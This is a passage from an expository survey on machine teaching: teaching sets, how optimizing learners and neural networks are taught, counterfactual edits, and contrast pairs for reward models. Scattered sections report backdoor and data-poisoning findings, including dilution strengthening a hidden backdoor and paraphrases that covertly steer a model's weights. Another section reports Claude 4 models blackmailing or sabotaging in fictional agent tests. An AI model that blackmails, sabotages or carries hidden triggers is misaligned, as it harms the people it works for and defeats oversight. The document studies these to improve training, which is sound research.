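For larger classes, the smallest set may be too big to use. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) proved that the teaching dimension is exponential for a class of fairly small logical formulas built without negation.

### Learners that settle on one rule

A version-space learner keeps every rule that fits the examples, but most machine-learning methods return a single rule by minimizing some measure of error, which can make teaching much easier. If a cutoff can fall anywhere on a continuous line, no finite set of examples leaves exactly one cutoff in the version space, so the teaching dimension is infinite. But Liu and Zhu point out that two examples teach any cutoff exactly to a support vector machine (SVM), which puts the boundary midway between the nearest approved and rejected examples.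 The overseer places one example on each side of the cutoff, at equal distances from it.

Zhu and colleagues describe teaching such a learner as one optimization problem nested inside another. This is the starting point of machine teaching, the study of how to design training data for a known target. One version is

$$\min_{D}\ \lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 + \eta\,|D| \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(x,y,\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

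In the second part, the learner chooses the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize its error $\ell$ on the data plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. In the first part, the overseer chooses a dataset $D$ that brings those weights close to the target $\theta^*$, with a penalty of $\eta$ for each example. The classic teaching dimension is a special case in which the learner returns its whole version space and the overseer accepts only the exact target. Data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to control the resulting model, has the same structure.

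The penalty can make correct labels teach the wrong rule. Suppose the target is $y = 2x$, so that $\theta^* = 2$, and the learner uses ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus the penalty. From one example $(x, y)$ it learns

$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda} .$$

If $\lambda = 1$ and the overseer shows the true value $y = 2$ at $x = 1$, the learner learns a slope of 1. To get a slope of 2, the overseer has to show $y = 4$, a false label that exactly offsets the penalty. With a true label at $x = 10$, the slope is about 1.98, so an honest overseer can get close to 2 this way but never reach it.

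Liu and Zhu calculated teaching dimensions for three common linear learners. The table covers learners without an offset term, whose boundary always passes through the origin. "Exact weights" means the learner must end up with the target's weights, and "boundary" means it only has to classify everything as the target does.

| Learner | Examples to teach exact weights | Examples to teach the boundary |
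|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | does not apply |
| Support vector machine | $\lceil \lambda \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 \rceil$ | 1 |
| Logistic regression | $\lceil \lambda \lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 / \tau_{\max} \rceil$ | 1 |

The brackets mean rounding up, and $\tau_{\max}$ is a constant of about 0.28. If $\lambda\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 = 10$, an SVM needs 10 examples for exact weights and logistic regression needs 36. A strong penalty pulls the weights toward zero, and for these two learners each example can offset only part of that pull. Ridge regression needs one example because the overseer can make the example's numerical label as large as necessary. With an offset term, ridge regression needs two examples, and the other two learners each need two to learn the boundary.

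The number of features does not appear in the table. An SVM that separates two examples perfectly gives each feature a weight proportional to the difference in its values between them, so a feature with the same value in both gets no weight. If an overseer approves one answer and rejects another that differs only in correctness, the SVM will rely on correctness alone, whether there are 20 other features or 20,000. A version-space learner that saw the same pair would still have $2^{19}$, or 524,288, of the 20-feature rules left. In the example with three relevant features, the SVM would not need the second approved answer, because its preference for small weights already excludes the features that never vary.

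That preference does not help if spurious features vary with the label. If the approved answer is also long and the rejected one short, length and correctness get equal weight, and the SVM can't classify answers where the two conflict. So the overseer of an SVM mainly has to avoid accidental differences between approved and rejected answers, while the overseer of a version-space learner also has to vary irrelevant features among the approved ones.

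### Neural networks and language models

Training a neural network also produces one rule, but nobody has a formula like Liu and Zhu's for a modern language model. Recent work provides bounds in simplified settings, experiments on small models, and a practical way to search for training data.

In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many labelled examples it takes to confirm that a model computes exactly the intended function. The smallest such set is a teaching set. They start with circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Some functions have small teaching sets among circuits of a given size. But if the class also includes circuits with one more gate, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with input length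 for every function in the original class.

In the proof, the extra gate can detect one particular input pattern and override the circuit's output there, leaving all other outputs unchanged. There are $2^n$ possible patterns of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, and an example exposes an override only if it has that override's pattern. The "approve nothing" problem therefore arises for almost any rule. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for an idealized transformer, where one more attention head and a slightly wider internal representation are enough to hide an exception.

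If the overseer accepts a fixed error rate, such as 0.1%, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. However, 0.1% of all possible inputs can still be a huge number of mistakes.

These bounds cover every function the weights could represent, but training may rarely produce the worst cases. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. They trained 150 for each number length and considered only models that passed checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. With 10-bit numbers, 140 of the 150 made no errors on a much larger test set. The other ten each erred on different inputs. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but random sampling would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so. With 12-bit numbers,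 44 models made errors. So training avoided the worst case most of the time, but the remaining errors were hard to find by random sampling. They leave open how much the biases of training reduce the number of examples needed.

A set that identifies a rule in theory may still fail to teach it to a network. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) gave transformers Goldman and Kearns's teaching sets as examples in a prompt. One of their five tasks used the rules that require or forbid certain features. Transformers trained on prompts that began with a teaching set predicted perfectly as soon as the set ended. Those trained on random examples gained nothing from a teaching set at test time and still needed more examples. A transformer trained on both kinds of prompt handled each nearly optimally. Simple feedforward networks trained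 by gradient descent on the teaching set alone did not learn the rule and needed many more examples.

The models trained only on teaching sets did badly when the prompt started with random examples. They had apparently learned to rely on the form of the examples, so their success is partly evidence that a network can learn a teaching convention. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model would draw the same conclusions from five well-chosen answers.

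Gradient descent can also fail for computational reasons. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) analyzes a single attention layer that has to learn which input bits a rule requires. Trained only on inputs and labels, the layer cannot identify the relevant bits efficiently, even from exponentially many examples. When training also supervises the intermediate steps, the first update already indicates which bits are relevant.

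An overseer can also tackle the two-level problem directly by tracing each example's effect through the learner's training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to do this for large models. A metagradient measures how the trained model's score would change if one example counted slightly more in training. The method starts with a random selection of data and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that improves the score.

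In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) used metagradients to write new data instead of selecting it. They trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, and rewarded each paraphrase by its metagradient for a chosen measure on a second model. In one experiment, the measure was how closely the changes in a patch of GPT-2's weights matched a QR code. After 96 training steps on the paraphrases, the signs of those changes formed a code that a phone could scan. In a smaller version that targeted a picture of the number 67, the paraphrases still looked ordinary.

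The method depended on an accurate model of the learner. The generator learned to produce effective data when Thrush and colleagues computed metagradients as if the second model trained with Adam, a common optimizer, but not when they assumed stochastic gradient descent, a simpler one. In the version with the number 67, the only perfect copy came on the second attempt, from a generator whose rewards reflected all 96 training steps.

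These datasets are much larger than a five-example teaching set. GPT-2 trained on 98,304 paraphrases in each round of the QR experiment. Thrush and colleagues also did not try to control which of two features a model generalizes from. The measure could in principle be the model's error on disagreement cases, but an overseer with enough of them to compute that error reliably could just train on them.

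### When the overseer knows less than the theory assumes

The five-example set relies on an overseer who knows the intended rule, labels every example correctly and has the same list of features as the learner. To design a set for an optimizing learner, the overseer must also know the learner's algorithm.

Overseers often cannot write down the rule they want, even when they can recognize a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues note that such overseers can still supply carefully chosen examples and judge the result by the learner's errors on a test set. But they lose the guarantee, because they cannot list the rival rules and check that the examples rule out each one.

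A minimal teaching set also leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose the overseer accidentally approves the third answer in the table, which is relevant and polite but incorrect. The labels still fit exactly one rule, "approve if relevant and polite", so the learner ignores correctness and there is no contradiction that might reveal the error. Repeating each kind of example with different content gives the overseer a chance to catch the mistake.

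A classic teaching set works for any learner that considers the right class of rules and fits the data, so uncertainty about the algorithm matters less there. In ridge regression it matters a lot. An overseer who assumes $\lambda = 1$ will show $y = 4$ at $x = 1$ to teach a slope of 2, but if $\lambda$ is 3, the learner will arrive at a slope of 1. Zhu and colleagues point out that no finite dataset can teach the exact target while $\lambda$ is unknown, but that the overseer can probe the learner. If the learner's predictions are noiseless and it predicts 1 at $x = 1$ after that example, the overseer can work out that $\lambda = 3$ and correct the next label. If the learner is a complete black box, the overseer can still try different datasets and keep those that give good results, which is closer to how people train language models in practice.

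The assumption about features is probably the weakest one for an overseer of language models. Suppose the learner can also use a 21st feature that the overseer never listed, such as whether the answer contains a semicolon, and all five examples contain one. The intended rule and a version that also requires a semicolon would both fit the examples. With 10 unlisted features that never vary across the examples, 1,024 rules would fit.

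Random data is better at ruling out features the overseer hasn't listed. An unlisted feature present in half of all approved answers has a 50% chance of being constant across two of them, and almost no chance of being constant across 59. A small chosen set is therefore efficient for the features the overseer has thought of but weak for the rest. An overseer can get some of both advantages by adding chosen examples where the listed features disagree to a larger, more varied dataset.

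### When teacher and student represent the items differently

Even with a complete list of features, the overseer and the learner may disagree about which items are similar. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses an experiment to separate this problem from errors in the teacher's knowledge. A teacher and a student each have their own grid of the same items, with less similar items placed farther apart. The teacher believes it knows every item's category and reveals one labelled example from each category. In the simulations, the student gives every other item the label of the nearest example on its own grid.

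The researchers mislabelled some items on the teacher's grid to set its error rate, and independently shuffled items between the grids to reduce what they call representational alignment. The teacher picks the item nearest the center of each category, which is a sensible choice if the student has the same grid. After shuffling, that item may sit at the edge of the category on the student's grid or among items from another category, and the student will spread its label to the wrong neighbors. In simulations, students of well-aligned teachers who made errors sometimes did better than students of accurate but poorly aligned ones.

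Sucholutsky and colleagues then ran the task with 480 people as students and simulations as teachers. Some students saw blank cells on a 6-by-6 grid, and others saw stick-figure dinosaurs on a 7-by-7 grid. Students' accuracy generally rose with alignment. They were about as accurate with a teacher who made no errors and had an alignment of 0.3 as with one who had a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8.

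The evidence for the second half of that comparison is indirect. All the teachers that people learned from were free of errors. The researchers simulated errors afterwards by changing the true labels and rescoring the participants' answers, so the study does not show how people respond to a teacher who makes mistakes. The effect of alignment was also less regular when each column of the grid was a category. The correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.59 for blank cells in columns, which is not statistically significant with six levels of alignment, and 0.86 for dinosaurs in columns. Several participants had labelled the columns in tiling patterns instead of by the nearest example, so the teacher's assumption about how they learned was also wrong.

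It helps to check whether examples that look similar to an overseer are also similar for the model. Two answers that a person regards as identical except for one fact may also differ in tokens or sentence structure, and the model may learn from those differences more easily. The overseer can follow Zhu and colleagues' suggestion to probe the learner by showing the model a few examples and seeing which new items it treats the same way.

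Adapting examples to the learner gets harder when there are several learners. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated teachers that searched for the examples with the best average result across a class of students with different grids. Average accuracy was high for a single student, fell quickly as the class grew and then leveled off. An overseer who uses one dataset to train several different models may face a similar compromise. The simulation gives only a rough idea of how large that compromise would be, because the students' grids never changed, whereas a neural network's representations change as it trains.

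## Writing contrasting examples in practice

An overseer can write most of the examples needed to separate the competing features using two operations, contrast and variation. To create contrast, the overseer changes the intended feature and holds everything else fixed, so the label changes. Variation means changing the irrelevant features while keeping the intended one, so the label stays the same.

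Suppose someone asks when the Thirty Years' War ended, and the overseer starts from an answer that is correct, long and confident.

| Operation | Answer | Correct | Long and confident | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "The war undoubtedly ended in 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia settled the conflicts within the Holy Roman Empire." | yes | yes | approve |
| Contrast | The same sentence with "1658" | no | yes | reject |
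| Variation | "1648, I think." | yes | no | approve |

These three answers form the teaching set for this example, which needs both the contrast and the variation. A model trained on the contrast alone could still learn "approve if correct and long", and one trained on the variation alone could still learn "approve if correct or long". If the overseer compares answers in pairs, they prefer the correct answer in the contrast pair and mark the variation pair as a tie.

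Contrast can also isolate a harmful feature. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that has little effect on its own can give a small model a hidden backdoor.

### How people choose examples unaided

In theory, an overseer can teach a cutoff with two examples, one on either side. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, tested whether people do this. They asked 31 participants to sort cards with photographs of objects along a ruler by how easy the objects are to grasp, with a building at one end and a toothbrush at the other. The participants wrote on the back of each card whether a person could pick the object up with one hand. They then taught this distinction to a humanlike robot by holding up as few cards as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement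 with its gaze and learned nothing, which kept the experience the same for everyone.

No participant started near their own cutoff. Twenty began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. Participants used about eight cards on average. Fourteen worked inward from the two extremes, and another 14 moved along the ruler from one end. The remaining three, all among the 16 participants who could explain their choices in their own words, showed only graspable objects. Khan and colleagues suspect that these three felt their explanations made negative examples unnecessary.

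Starting with extremes may be sensible if the learner could be attending to the wrong feature. A toothbrush and a building differ in graspability, but also in color, material and age. Khan and colleagues model a learner that picks one cutoff on one feature, at random, from all those that fit the examples. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values of the intended feature in the approved and the rejected example, on a scale from 0 to 1 with the true cutoff at ½. Let $c$ be the total difference between the two examples in all irrelevant features. The learner's expected error is then

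$$R = \frac{(\tfrac12 - b)^2 + (a - \tfrac12)^2 + c}{2(a - b + c)} ,$$

which is lowest at

$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}, \qquad b = 1 - a .$$

A cutoff on an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, which is usually worse than a cutoff on the intended feature. Moving $a$ and $b$ apart makes the learner more likely to pick the intended feature. With ten features that vary at random, $c$ averages 3, and the best first pair is at 0.94 and 0.06. Further examples rule out irrelevant features, so the best pairs get closer together, at roughly 0.82 and 0.18 for the second pair and 0.70 and 0.30 for the third.

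If the overseer makes one example by editing the other, the irrelevant features don't differ. Then $c$ is zero, and the formula puts both examples right at the cutoff. So an overseer who can edit should make the two examples as close as possible, while one who can only pick from existing items has reason to start with extreme ones.

People who can edit don't necessarily do this either. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, asked 160 people to teach a simulated robot a category of cartoon face. Each face had 8 or 16 yes-or-no features, of which 2 to 8 mattered. An angry face, for example, needed a certain brow and a certain mouth. The interface highlighted the relevant features and supplied the correct labels, so participants only had to choose which faces to show. Half got no advice beyond the promise of a bonus for teaching the best robot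 with the fewest examples. The other half got step-by-step instructions for building the smallest teaching set: two faces in the category that differ in every irrelevant feature, then a series of faces outside it, each with one relevant feature changed and the previous one changed back.

| | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 80 |
| Left the robot with only the right rule | 17 | 41 |
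| Taught optimally | 1 | 17 |
| Robot's accuracy after the optimal number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The robot classified a face only if all its remaining rules agreed, so the accuracy figures count every "not sure" as a miss.

Unguided participants often changed the irrelevant features one at a time. This wastes examples on this learner, though it may help a human pupil who can't follow several changes at once. Guided participants mostly got the approved faces right but made mistakes on the rejected ones, because they forgot to restore the previous feature or lost track of which features they had already changed. Many didn't notice their mistakes, since 57 of the 80 reported no problems with the instructions. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that keeps earlier examples visible and lets people edit from them. Another option is for the person to supply the first two faces and the learner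 to ask about one-feature changes.

A looser instruction also helped, though less. In a second experiment, 40 people were told to make faces in the category as different from one another as possible, and to make faces outside it that almost belonged. Some didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop. In a third experiment, people taught a classifier to tell polar bears from other animals using only the colors in a photograph. Those given the looser instruction showed it more animals in snow, which was useful, but also a particular panda, which resembles a polar bear to a person but didn't have similar colors in the photograph. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that all these results concern specific learners, and that the examples people choose naturally might be optimal for a different one.

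### Paying people to edit until the label flips

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected contrasts on a larger scale. They paid online workers to rewrite about 2,500 film reviews so that a positive review became negative or the reverse. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "worst ever" scene to a "wildest ever" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65. Adding such label-flipping edits to the original examples produces counterfactually augmented data.

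The table shows the accuracy of two models on original and revised reviews. The Bi-LSTM, an older kind of text network, had no earlier training, whereas BERT had already learned from a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
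| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The Bi-LSTM did little better than chance on edited reviews until its training data included some. A simple linear classifier shows why the edits help. Trained on original reviews alone, it associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors had no reason to alter these words when they changed a review's sentiment, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often under both labels and stopped predicting either. This worked without anyone first listing genre as a spurious feature, which is an advantage over a small teaching set that an overseer designs around a list of features.

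Models trained on both original and revised reviews usually did better on other material too. On Amazon product reviews, training on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.7% and BERT's from 80.0% to 85.1%. But the revisions differed from the originals in more than sentiment, since BERT could learn to tell them apart with 77.3% accuracy.

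### When the edits are too narrow

If an editor changes only one feature, a model may not learn to use other features that also matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with a sentence about a woman whose two children are eating pizza. "The two children are eating something" follows from that sentence. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which makes it a contradiction. Both versions contain "two", so a simple model trained on this pair gives the number no weight. It then fails on "the three children are eating something", which is also false.

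An overseer of the long, confident answers could make the same mistake. Suppose a good answer has to be both correct and relevant, but the overseer writes contrasts only by changing a fact. Relevance, like length, is then the same on both sides of every pair, so a model can't learn from the pairs that relevance matters and length doesn't. In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He prove that editing only a small part of the valid signal can leave the learner worse off than no edits.

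They then tested this with RoBERTa on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each version trained on 1,400 examples. One saw only ordinary examples, and in each of the others half the examples were edits of a single type. The columns show accuracy on test examples made with each type of edit.

| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
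| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on word swaps or insertions got better at that type of edit and worse at the other three. Training on phrase swaps hurt performance on the other types less, probably because that category is broad and includes many word swaps. Training on narrow edits doesn't always hurt, since on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on word swaps improved accuracy on several other types.

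Joshi and He found that a wider mix of edit types improved accuracy on a different dataset even when the number of examples stayed the same. Collecting more edits didn't improve it, presumably because the workers kept making the same kinds of edits. For the sentence task, edited data beat ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa, the better-pretrained model, scored 70.0% on the new dataset with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data, whereas BERT scored about 60% with either.

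The edits also strengthened an existing spurious link between negation and contradiction. Adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and the share of negated sentences that were contradictions was even larger in the edited data than in the unedited data. On ordinary sentence pairs where a negated sentence was not a contradiction, models trained on the edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on unedited data.

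One response is to allow larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites that flip a review's sentiment and stay only broadly similar to the original. In some settings these worked better than the human edits. Larger rewrites change more of the features that matter, but the overseer has less control over the features that don't, and so probably needs more rewrites.

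### Teachers who judge generated changes

People tend to edit what comes to mind, which may not be what the model relies on. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, let the model's own behavior determine the edits. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A generator alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer.
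2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the feature that defines the category has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label, and the classifier trains again.

A classifier meant to detect blond hair may have seen few blond men. If the generator turns a blond woman into a blond man, the classifier may switch to "not blond". The teacher sees that the hair color hasn't changed, so the image becomes a new example of blond hair. The new examples therefore target the classifier's current mistakes. The teacher only has to recognize the intended feature and doesn't need to name the spurious one.

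Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, most of which had 1,000 images and a strong spurious correlation. They averaged accuracy over four groups, each of the two categories with and without the spurious feature.

| Task | Spurious feature | Before | After | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
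| Smiling | Copyright tag in the image | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital that supplied the slide | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

Several of the alternatives had an advantage because the researchers gave them labels showing which images contained the spurious feature. The new method also worked on the first two tasks when the correlation was perfect and the data therefore contained no disagreement cases. The generator creates such cases, whereas methods that give more weight to existing ones need the data to contain some.

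The teacher in these comparisons was usually another model, trained on data without the spurious correlation, so the table shows what near-ideal judgment can achieve. The researchers compared types of teacher only on the task with squares, and with a weaker correlation. A human teacher improved the classifier, and so did an automatic check of whether the change fell on the relevant part of the image. A control teacher that accepted or rejected changes at random drove the classifier down to chance. This shows that the gains came from the judgments, and that extra images without good judgments can make the classifier much worse.

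Results also depended heavily on the generator. With one alternative generator, the method improved the smiling classifier as much as before but did not improve the square and tissue classifiers. A teacher can only correct mistakes that the generator exposes, and some generators produce too little variety or mostly change features that cover few pixels.

### Contrasting pairs for reward models

Language models can now write contrasts easily, and much of the recent work uses these contrasts to train reward models. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) apply both operations. A language model first lists the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an existing answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

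For ties, the researchers take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \bigl[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\bigr] .$$

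The first sum rewards the model for scoring the preferred answer higher. The loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal. With $\lambda = 1$, the value the researchers used, this loss is about 0.69 at $\Delta = 0$ and 1.13 at $\Delta = 2$.

When a language model rewrites an answer to be less clear, it may also make it longer, so a reward model trained on the pair learns both differences. Attaching the same pair to an unrelated question and labeling it a tie trains the reward model to give the difference in length no value by itself. In principle, though, the reward model could fit these ties and still favor length whenever an answer is on topic. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that avoid this problem. They rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style, although the match in content was imperfect.

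A reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 81.2% after ordinary training and 82.5% with an earlier method of adding data. The gain over the earlier method was largest on safety questions, at about 12 percentage points. On another test, which rewords or clutters answers without changing their meaning, accuracy was up to 9.1 points higher and improved on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But a model built on Qwen 2.5 did about three points worse than the earlier method on the hard chat questions.

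Each kind of tie improved results over contrasts alone. The unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and the ties with matched content did best on the test with reworded answers. Srivastava and colleagues never told the reward model which features were spurious, so this approach may also help with features that nobody has listed. But it depends on the language model's list of good qualities. If the list omits one, the contrasts could teach the reward model to ignore that quality, as Joshi and He's narrow edits did.

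Other methods target known biases, and how they label the altered answer matters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes pairs in which one answer is deliberately made longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon. To avoid confusing these features with side effects of rewriting, the researchers had a language model reverse the change in a second rewrite, then compared the two rewrites. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of the pairs. Further training on pairs where the altered answer is labeled as worse cut the disagreement to 32.5%, with little change in RewardBench scores.

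Making the altered answer lose is reasonable for vagueness, which usually makes an answer worse. But if the longer of two equally good answers always loses, a reward model can learn a new bias toward short answers. The overcorrected models in *One Bias After Another* preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones. Marking the pair as a tie is closer to what the overseer means, which is that length doesn't matter.

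*RewardExplainer* (2026) instead avoids the problem by adding the superficial feature to an answer that was already worse. In the running example, this would mean lengthening a wrong answer and marking a correct one as preferred. The pair shows that length can't compensate for an error, but doesn't imply that length is a fault. *DynaCF* (2026) changes the surface features of preferred answers with fixed rules rather than free rewriting, which makes accidental changes to the content less likely.

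An overseer may not have to write every case. For one of its tests, *BiasReducer* (2026) selects 1,000 pairs from existing human comparisons where the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. An overseer could search for training examples in the same way. These pairs come with real human judgments, but the two answers usually differ in many other ways, so each pair gives weaker evidence about length than an edited pair would.

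### Varying what should not matter

Overseers can vary the prompt as well as the answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, and compares several ways of training a model to respond equally well to both. Training that only maximized a reward model's helpfulness score widened the differences in treatment.

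In safety training, the irrelevant feature can be the whole setting. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional tests where they acted as agents with tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the safety training data, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. The rules "behave well" and "behave well in a chat" fit those data equally well, but they differ once the model is working as an agent.

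In one experiment, researchers added definitions of tools the model could call to training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were never useful for the request. Mixing these conversations into the training made scores improve faster than the original chats alone did on agent tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Nothing in the added conversations closely resembled these tests.

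Kutasov and colleagues say in the post's introduction that this training substantially reduced misaligned actions, but in the detailed results they describe the improvement as small but significant. They also added the tool definitions together with longer and more varied system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Some of these prompts were written to make the harmful request sound acceptable, which makes the decision harder as well as changing the setting. They don't report the effect of the tools separately. To find out whether the tools alone would help, an overseer could train one version with the original system prompts and another with the new ones.

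## When the learner assumes that examples were chosen to teach

So far, examples have conveyed information through their labels, which eliminate every rule that would have labelled them differently. A learner can get more from an example by also considering why the overseer chose it. Suppose an overseer has one of three rules in mind, "red", "square" or "red and square", and shows one object that fits it, choosing from a red square, a red circle and a blue square. If the overseer shows the red square, its label eliminates none of the rules, because it fits all three. But an overseer who meant "red" could have shown the red circle, which fits only that rule, and one who meant "square" could have shown the blue square, which fits only "square". An overseer who meant "red and square" could only have shown the red square, so the choice is evidence for that rule.

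A pedagogical learner assumes that someone chose its examples to teach, and it draws conclusions from that choice. A literal learner treats the examples as if nobody had picked them for its benefit. The difference also matters when an overseer approves answers. Approving one correct, long answer is like showing one red square, with "correct" in place of "red" and "long" in place of "square".

### Three assumptions about where an example came from

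Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the difference in terms of sampling, the process that produces the examples. By Bayes' rule, a learner's belief in a rule $h$ after seeing data $d$ is

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')} .$$

The prior $P(h)$ is how probable the learner thought rule $h$ was before seeing the example, here 1/3 for each rule. The likelihood $P(d \mid h)$ is the chance of seeing this example if the rule is $h$, and it depends on how the learner thinks the overseer picks examples. In weak sampling, the overseer picks an object regardless of the rule and then says whether it fits. In strong sampling, the overseer picks at random from the objects that fit. In pedagogical sampling, the overseer picks the object that will help the learner most, or at least favors more helpful objects.

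| Sampling assumption | Chance of a red square if the rule is "red" | If "square" | If "red and square" | Belief in "red and square" after a red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Strong | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pedagogical, after one round of reasoning | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 2/3 |

A learner that assumes strong sampling (examples drawn at random from the objects that fit the rule) already favors the narrowest rule that fits, and this preference grows quickly with more examples. After three red squares, its belief in "red and square" would be 0.8, because three in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if red circles also qualified. The pedagogical learner favors that rule even more strongly after a single example.

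### The recursive model

The quarters in the last row come from two equations that Shafto and colleagues use to describe a teacher and a learner who each take the other into account:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \bigl(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\bigr)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

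In the first equation, the teacher is more likely to show examples that would lead the learner to the right rule. A large $\alpha$ means the teacher nearly always shows the best example, and $\alpha = 0$ means the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule with the probability of the teacher's choices as the likelihood.

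Each equation depends on the other, so the calculation has to start somewhere. Starting from weak sampling, one round goes as follows.

1. A literal learner would give "red" a probability of 1/3 after a red square and 1 after a red circle.
2. An overseer who means "red" picks between the two objects in proportion to these numbers, and so shows the red square with probability $\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = \frac14$. The same goes for "square". An overseer who means "red and square" can only show the red square.
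3. A learner who knows this gives "red and square" a probability of $\frac{1}{1 + 1/4 + 1/4} = \frac23$ after a red square, and gives each of the other two rules 1/6.

If the overseer plans for this new learner, and the learner takes that into account, the 2/3 becomes 7/9, then 5/6, and approaches 1 with further rounds. In the limit, the pair has a perfect convention: a red circle means "red", a blue square means "square" and a red square means both. The starting point affects how fast they approach it, and one round from strong sampling gives 5/7 instead of 2/3. In other problems the equations can have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one the pair reaches.

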